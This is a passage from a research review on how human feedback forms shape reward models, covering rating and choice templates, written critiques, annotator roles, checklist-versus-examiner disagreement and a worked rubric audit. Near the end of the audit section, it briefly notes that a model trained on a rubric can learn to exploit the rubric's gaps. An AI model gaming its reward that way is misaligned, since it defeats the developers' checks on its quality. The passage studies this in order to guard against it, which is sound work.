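Models trained on ratings and models trained on choices did about equally well when the choices included how strongly annotators preferred one answer. Combining ratings and choices worked best, and further adjusting that model's weights raised its score to 94.1. The two templates recorded partly different information. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

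The last two rows give the fairest test of the justifications because they use the same kind of judge model. Adding people's explanations lowered the score by 1.9 points. The researchers suspect that a model can work out why an answer won more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. Alternatively, most of the training may have gone into predicting the wording of the explanation instead of the verdict. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and that more structured explanations might help. RewardBench also grades only the pick, so a model gets no credit for a better reason.

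The cleaning removed some of the most informative comments. The researchers wanted every justification to state which answer was better, so they discarded the 7.6% that didn't. Some of these listed each answer's strengths and weaknesses without choosing one, and others called the answers equal, which the template didn't allow. The researchers also dropped a tenth of the tasks because annotators disagreed too widely, although those are the tasks where a developer most needs to know the reasons for the disagreement.

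NVIDIA's next dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has 40,476 comparisons, but its annotators had to write only one or two sentences of justification. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, measured what these comments add. When a simple statistical model already had an annotator's choice and its strength, adding the comment barely improved its predictions of which answer the majority preferred. The comment did help predict how strong the preference was, but a row of buttons can record that with less effort. As with RewardBench, a bare choice is bound to do well on a test of predicting the winner.

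### Critiques that help a model revise

Free-form critiques may be more useful for improving an answer than for scoring it. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques of 50 to 250 words from more than 7,000 annotators and had other annotators use them to edit the answers. They then trained one model to write such critiques and another to make the edits. When a chatbot drafts an answer, the first model critiques it and the second revises it.

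Critiques and edits raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. A stronger chatbot improved from 85.0 to 87.0, and reached 92.7 when the system produced many drafts and critiques and picked the best result.

To see whether the critiques mattered, the researchers trained an editing model without them. It did worse than a matching model with critiques on Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4, with overlapping margins of error), but better on the simpler requests in AlpacaEval (67.4 against 64.4). Critiques may therefore be worth the effort mainly when requests are hard enough that the editing model needs directions.

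A small human evaluation was consistent with the automatic tests. Three annotators judged each of 50 pairs of answers, and 44 pairs remained after the researchers removed those with an invalid answer. The full system's answer was better in 16 pairs, about the same in 21 and worse in 7.

### From a paragraph back to yes or no

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turned the HelpSteer3 critiques into yes-or-no criteria. A language model read each critique and listed the qualities it mentioned, quoting the words that supported each one. For example, the model might extract "includes inline comments: no" from a remark that some code needed more explanation.

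The model extracted about 1.2 million of these judgements, and the researchers kept about 100,000. They removed every "partially" judgement, because nobody could say whether that meant 10% or 90%. The rule that removed the most judgements required each of the other annotators to have made a similar point, so it excluded any complaint that only one person had made. More than half of the remaining criteria were single words, such as "clarity".

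Even so, a reward model trained on the criteria outperformed one trained on comparisons of the same answers:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on criteria, using the best-fitting criterion for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Trained on criteria, using only "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |

In the second row, the researchers told the reward model which quality mattered in each part of the test, information the comparison-trained model didn't have. The last row shows the results without that help, and most of the advantage on JudgeBench disappears. A chatbot trained with the criteria also did much better on a newer version of Arena Hard than one trained with the comparisons (55.6 against 47.5). However, its reward model reasoned at length before each verdict and the other reward model didn't, so the critiques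 may not account for all of the improvement.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba used human critiques to check a judge model's reasons. They point out that a judge with two options can pick the right one by luck. In one example, a judge calls two answers about the French Revolution accurate and correctly prefers one because it is better organised, but a person had noticed historical errors in the other. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A mismatch isn't always a flaw, because two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

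The Alibaba researchers gave a judge model a bonus if it picked the right answer and its main points overlapped enough with those in the human critique. This reduces the critique to a list of points, then to a degree of overlap, and finally to a yes or no. The bonus raised a small judge model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (These averages come from the individual scores, which don't match the paper's stated overall figure of 64.8%.) The gain was larger when the judges were used to train chatbots. In 52.3% of comparisons, four other judge models preferred the answer from the chatbot whose judge was trained with the bonus, and in 39.4% they preferred the other chatbot's answer.

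*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports the strongest result for keeping the full text, though it used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert instead of human annotators. Claude wrote a detailed assessment of each short story by a much smaller model, then gave the story a score. Ye and Benton trained reward models to imitate the expert so that it didn't have to judge every story. With a reward model trained only on the scores, the stories started to get worse within 200 steps, even after the reward model was updated with new scores. With a reward model trained on the same number of full assessments, the stories improved as much as when the expert scored every one, using a third as many expert judgements. In a smaller experiment, the assessments worked equally well with and without the scores.

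When Ye and Benton condensed the feedback into a rubric, they got only about 35% of the possible improvement, though from fewer expert judgements. The reward model trained on text also wrote an assessment before scoring, which may explain some of its advantage. People's comments may not work as well, because the expert model reasoned before it scored, while a person may choose first and look for a reason afterwards.

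### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

All these methods assume that annotators know why they chose as they did. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

The annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose the second answer slightly more often than the first (41.6% against 36.5%), though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. A language model classified 61.4% of the annotators' written justifications as discussing correctness and only 1.4% as discussing whether an answer matched the user's style or beliefs. The researchers take this as a sign that annotators followed instructions to focus on substance. But an annotator swayed by a flattering answer might not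 notice or admit it, and the instructions had told annotators which reasons were good.

Asking people for reasons may even change their preferences. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that *Consumer Reports* experts had ranked from best to nearly worst. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' was 0.11 for students who gave reasons and 0.55 for those who didn't. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to fit.

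In a second experiment, students chose college courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who rated every attribute of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students who just chose. Rating every attribute is close to filling in a rubric, so a detailed template could have the same effect as asking for reasons.

The jam experiment had only 49 participants, and experts have no special authority over what a student should enjoy. A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues used people's own later opinions instead. Students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it weeks later. A related effect, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise, held up in a large 2014 replication, but its size depended heavily on when people wrote the description.

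The effect also has limits. Wilson and colleagues reported in 1989 that explaining an attitude disrupted it less in people who knew the subject well, so a doctor judging medical advice may be less affected than a student tasting jam. Looking for reasons should help when the task is to find a mistake. Developers can keep the explanation from changing a choice by recording the choice first, but annotators who know they will have to justify every choice may still start to prefer answers that are easy to defend.

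### Cost, fluency and privacy

Written feedback takes much longer than a click, so *EnGRICH* (2026) assumes that only a small share of a dataset will have human critiques. Its method learns the main points from these critiques and applies them to pairs labeled only with a choice. The Alibaba researchers use a similar method. Most of the reasons in the data are therefore a model's predictions of what a person would have said.

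Annotators also differ in how well they write. About half of the opening statements in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave a preference without a "because". In *HelpSteer3*, annotators wrote every critique in English, and their critiques of answers in other languages averaged 339 characters, compared with 438 overall. The researchers think these critiques were shorter because the requests were simpler, but some annotators may also have found it hard to explain themselves in English. A method that extracts criteria from text gives more influence to people who can name several faults in one paragraph.

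Comments can reveal more about their writers than clicks do. The annotator who wrote about a father with chest pain might have been describing a real emergency, and removing the annotator's name wouldn't necessarily hide who wrote the comment. Deleting the personal details would protect the annotator but could also remove the explanation of why the delay mattered.

A model that reads the comments can also impose its own categories. It might put the complaint about the ambulance under "clarity", although every sentence in that answer was clear. For *RLBFF*, three volunteers checked 126 extracted criteria against the critiques, and a majority of the volunteers accepted 88.9% of the criteria. They checked whether each criterion matched the critique, not whether the model had left something out. As with qualitative coding, keeping the original comments lets someone check for omissions.

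### What people can't put into words

Comments are best at restoring what the annotator noticed and could name, such as a misplaced instruction or a particular false statement. They can also show that two annotators understood "harmful" differently, which repeated votes can't do. If the annotators' values differ, however, a developer still has to decide whose view should count. Annotators also can't explain errors they miss, and crowdworkers often missed errors when an answer sounded confident.

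Skilled people also notice things they can't describe. An experienced doctor may sense that an answer would alarm a patient but be unable to say which phrase is responsible. Editing can capture some of this skill, because the doctor can rewrite the answer until it sounds right without explaining the changes.

Editors in *HelpSteer3* were supposed to follow other people's written critiques. The researchers used edits based on the editor's own opinion as examples of bad edits, because these tended to shorten the answer and deleting text is easy. But requiring editors to follow the critiques also excluded any improvement that an editor could make but nobody had put into words.

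## How can one test what a template leaves out?

To find out what a template omits, a developer has to compare the feedback recorded with it to another judgement of the same responses. Which judgement to use depends on what the annotators are there to do.

### Whose judgement is the standard?

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under "extension", annotators judge as the system's designers would with enough time. Under "evidence", they help the designers learn a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or learn what a community thinks. Under "authority", they decide on the public's behalf, like a small legislature, and the designers have reason to accept the result even when they disagree with it.

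Coyne finds all three in developers' papers, usually without explicit defence. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Jury learning comes closer to authority, because developers must choose which groups of annotators decide, and in what proportion.

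The same loss can be harmless in one role and serious in another. Take the reply about picking a lock, which two of five annotators called harmful, and suppose the developer keeps only the majority's "not harmful":

| Role | What the developer wants to know | Cost of losing the two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does the reply break company policy? | Little, if the majority applied the policy correctly |
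| Evidence about facts | Do replies like this lead to break-ins? | Possibly a lot, if the two know something the others don't |
| Evidence about opinion | How many people object? | The answer itself, which was 40% |
| Authority | What would the public allow? | Perhaps little for one vote, but nobody can see whether the same people always lose |

The right test also depends on the annotators' role. A company that wants annotators to apply its own policy can have its designers judge a sample of the same items and count how often they disagree with the annotators. Neither that count nor kappa is the right test of what a community thinks. Authority is the hardest role to claim. Coyne thinks annotators have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the company consents to their authority, so a data vendor's usual workforce wouldn't qualify.

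Coyne proposes splitting annotation by dimension, since one chatbot needs several kinds of judgement. The company would choose the chatbot's tone, people with medical knowledge would check doses, and a representative sample would report whether quoted song lyrics are offensive. A representative group would also decide whether the chatbot takes a stance on political controversies.

This would stop developers from undermining their own work, for example by asking what the community finds offensive and then removing annotators who disagree with the staff. But it costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such weights, and that developers can ask which role should set them. That would make the decision easier to criticise.

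The split also assumes that the dimensions are separable, and a list of dimensions can have gaps, as a list of criteria can. Coyne would mostly leave style to the company, but a patient's life may depend on something that looks like style, such as where an answer puts the advice to call an ambulance.

### Where checklists and examiners disagree

Medical schools often have a second judgement to hand, because many OSCE examiners give each student both a checklist score and a global grade. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, looked for stations where the two led to different results. They set each station's pass mark by fitting a line through the grades and checklist scores and taking the score that the line predicts for a borderline grade. One station had these results for 230 students:

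| | Clear pass or better from the examiner | Borderline or fail from the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The verdicts conflict for 35 students, or 15%. To see whether the conflicts lean one way, Pell and colleagues used McNemar's test:

(26 − 9)² / (26 + 9) = 8.3

A value above 3.84 is unlikely if both kinds of conflict are equally common. They also devised a measure that takes the size of the whole group into account:

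(26 − 9)² / (0.10 × 230) = 12.6

Pell and colleagues consider a 0.10 share of conflicts tolerable and suggest investigating any station with a value of 4 or more. Both measures are zero when the two kinds of conflict are equally common, so a station with 50 of each would seem to have no problem. A developer who uses these measures should also look at the plain percentage, which Pell and colleagues report too. The conflicts in the table are milder than they may seem, because all 26 students who passed only the checklist had borderline grades.

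The measures were most useful at stations that had seemed fine. One was about a doctor's legal duties after a patient's death. Its grades and checklist scores were reasonably well correlated, but 25 students passed the checklist without a clear pass from the examiner, while only 4 got a clear pass from the examiner but failed the checklist. A quarter of the students got a borderline grade, which Pell and colleagues take as a sign that examiners weren't sure what the station should measure.

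At another station, where the usual statistics were already poor, examiners gave a clear pass to 25 students who had failed the checklist, while only 8 students had the reverse result. The examiners were probably rewarding something the checklist left out. Over four years of exams, 15 to 20% of stations had a large disparity, a lopsided result among borderline students, or both.

Such a gap could come from unsafe or unprofessional behaviour that no checklist item covers, but it could also come from poor training, vague instructions or an eccentric examiner. Pell and colleagues used one school's exam records, which can't separate these causes. Their measures show which stations to investigate, and someone then has to find out what the examiners saw.

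Developers can also ask experts what a rubric should contain. For *DoGBench* (2026), a test of AI-written software documentation, researchers compared rubrics with criteria that the software's maintainers had supplied independently. On 21 items, the rubrics covered 89% of the maintainers' criteria, weighted by importance. In a separate check, the judge model's verdicts matched a human reference on 93.9% of 330 criteria. Separate checks let a developer tell whether a criterion is missing or misapplied.

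*Claw-Eval* (2026) instead had two auditors read the finished rubrics for 180 tasks and judge whether each one covered the key conditions for success. The auditors approved the vast majority. This is a weaker test for omissions, because people who have just read a list may struggle to think of what it lacks.

### Changing the task but not the responses

A developer can also look for instrument effects by changing the form while keeping the responses the same. The scoring formula is the easiest part to change, because a developer who has saved the verdict on each criterion can recalculate the totals without new judgements. When Homer and colleagues rescored their exam with simpler weights, few overall results changed, but 192 pass-or-fail decisions at individual stations did, a median of 14 per station.

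Changing the task itself requires new judgements, which are cheap when a language model makes them. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from the earlier study of five screen designs. They created 12 task designs by varying three things:

- whether the model labelled offensive language and hate speech separately or together, and in which order
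- whether it saw one tweet or six at a time
- whether it also had to state its confidence

Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, using the same definitions throughout. When a model repeated a design, the median kappa between its sets of labels was 0.91. Between designs, the median was 0.76, even though Reiter and colleagues first took the most common of the three labels, which should have removed some random variation. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all models and designs.

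The next table shows the margin of error for the share of tweets with each label, as more sources of variation are included:

| Sources of variation | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tweets | ±1.5 points | ±1.7 points |
| Plus repeated runs | ±1.6 points | ±1.8 points |
| Plus task design | ±11.1 points | ±11.4 points |
| Plus choice of model | ±12.8 points | ±17.7 points |

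A developer who ran one design many times would miss nearly all of this uncertainty. The last row applies to someone who could have picked any of several models, so the row above it is the relevant one for a developer committed to a single model.

Testing the designs on people wouldn't have predicted these effects. Showing both questions together raised the share of tweets that models labelled offensive by 2.7 percentage points, but had lowered it among people. Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't solve the problem either. The request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points, and the scores matched the model's own repeated answers better than they matched people's labels.

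Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two reasonable designs, but warn that two designs can reveal sensitivity without showing its full range. For example, showing six tweets at a time raised the share of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so a change that seems harmless with one model may matter with another. All 12 designs used the same basic wording, and changing it could add further variation. If two designs give different results, that is good evidence that the design matters, but matching results are only weak evidence that it doesn't. The comparison identifies responses worth reading closely, but it can't show which design is right or what either one lacks.

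### A worked audit

Suppose a company uses a rubric to score its chatbot's answers to health questions, and an answer passes if it scores at least 0.7. The company wants medically sound answers, so it needs evidence from people who know medicine. To audit the rubric, it picks 300 answers at random. A judge model scores them with the rubric, and nurses who have never seen the rubric say whether they would be happy for a patient to receive each answer.

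| | Nurse says yes | Nurse says no |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the rubric | 198 | 31 |
| Fails the rubric | 9 | 62 |

The verdicts conflict on 40 answers, or 13%. The 95% interval is

0.133 ± 1.96 × √(0.133 × 0.867 / 300)

or about 9.5% to 17%. McNemar's test gives 12.1, so the rubric's greater generosity is unlikely to be chance.

Other nurses then read the 40 answers and write a note on what matters most about each one, good or bad. They don't see the rubric or either verdict, which might influence what they write. Afterwards a researcher compares the notes with the criteria and finds that 24 of them name a quality the rubric lacks. These are the first three rows:

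| Apparent reason for the conflict | Answers | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent advice comes too late | 13 | Add a criterion, and cap the score of answers that fail it |
| The patient can't follow the advice, for example because they have no car | 7 | Add a criterion |
| The tone would frighten a patient | 4 | Keep a holistic check, because the nurses can't say which words are at fault |
| The judge model credited something that wasn't there | 8 | Fix the judge model or the wording of the criterion |
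| The first nurse missed a fault that the rubric caught | 5 | Leave the rubric alone |
| No clear reason | 3 | Ask more readers |

The 24 answers are 8% of the sample, but the rubric may miss something far more often than that. The nurses wrote notes only on conflicts, and the other 260 answers could have the same faults. The company should also collect notes on a random 40 of those. If the nurses mention late advice just as often in these notes, it may not be what caused the conflicts.

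Some conflicts may just reflect differences between nurses. To check, the company could have a second nurse judge 100 of the answers. If the two nurses conflict on about 13% of them, the rubric's verdicts differ from a nurse's no more often than another nurse's do. Having each nurse judge a few of the same answers again weeks later would show how consistent their own verdicts are.

The company wrote its changes to fit these 40 answers, so it should test the new rubric on fresh ones. It should also repeat the audit on any model it trains with the new rubric, again with readers who don't see the criteria, because a model can learn in training to exploit gaps that hardly affected the original answers.

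The audit can't find a fault that the rubric and the nurses both miss, such as a false claim about a drug that none of them knows. It may also miss rare dangers, since a fault that appears in none of the 300 answers could still affect up to about 1% of all answers. The audit relies on holistic judgements that may be wrong, as does Sadler's search for excellent work that a list undervalues. It tests only medical soundness, so a nurse's verdict wouldn't settle how the chatbot should discuss a disputed health policy.

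### Small additions to the form

Between audits, a few extra options on the form can catch some of what it would otherwise lose. A "both bad" button like Arena's helps only if the data record that answer separately. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can choose "both good" or "both bad", but the rankings count either answer as a tie, worth half a point. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. The data release described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* records "tie" and "both bad" separately, so other researchers can choose how to treat them.

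Even an ordinary tie is hard to interpret. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ties were more common on very easy or highly objective requests and were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found clearly more ties between models with similar win rates. The results may differ because the first analysis looked at single votes, which depend heavily on the request, and the second looked at averages over hundreds of votes. An annotator could make clear what a particular tie means by choosing between "equally good" and "too close to call".

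A "cannot judge" option prevents guesses from looking like opinions. It should be separate from an option for people who understand the item and think either answer is reasonable. Suppose ten people must say whether a joke is toxic, and they split five to five. Five may be sure of each answer, or all ten may find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, prove that forced yes-or-no answers alone can't distinguish these cases, even if nobody makes a mistake. They suggest adding a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge model as three forced ratings.

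A later version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks. Developers who checked judge models against forced choices could choose one that performed as much as 31% worse than the one they would have chosen if raters had been free to mark every reasonable answer. However, annotators can use such options to avoid difficult decisions, so a developer should watch for people who choose them unusually often.

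An open text box can catch qualities that nobody thought to list. It should come after the verdict, with a question such as "Did anything matter here that isn't on the form?" The form may still have missed something even if the box is empty.

Strict rules can also turn the comment box into another template. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to open with a fixed sentence stating which response was better and by how much, and to avoid lists and first-person statements. These rules make the comments easier to process, but they would have excluded a comment such as "If it was my dad I'd have stopped reading."
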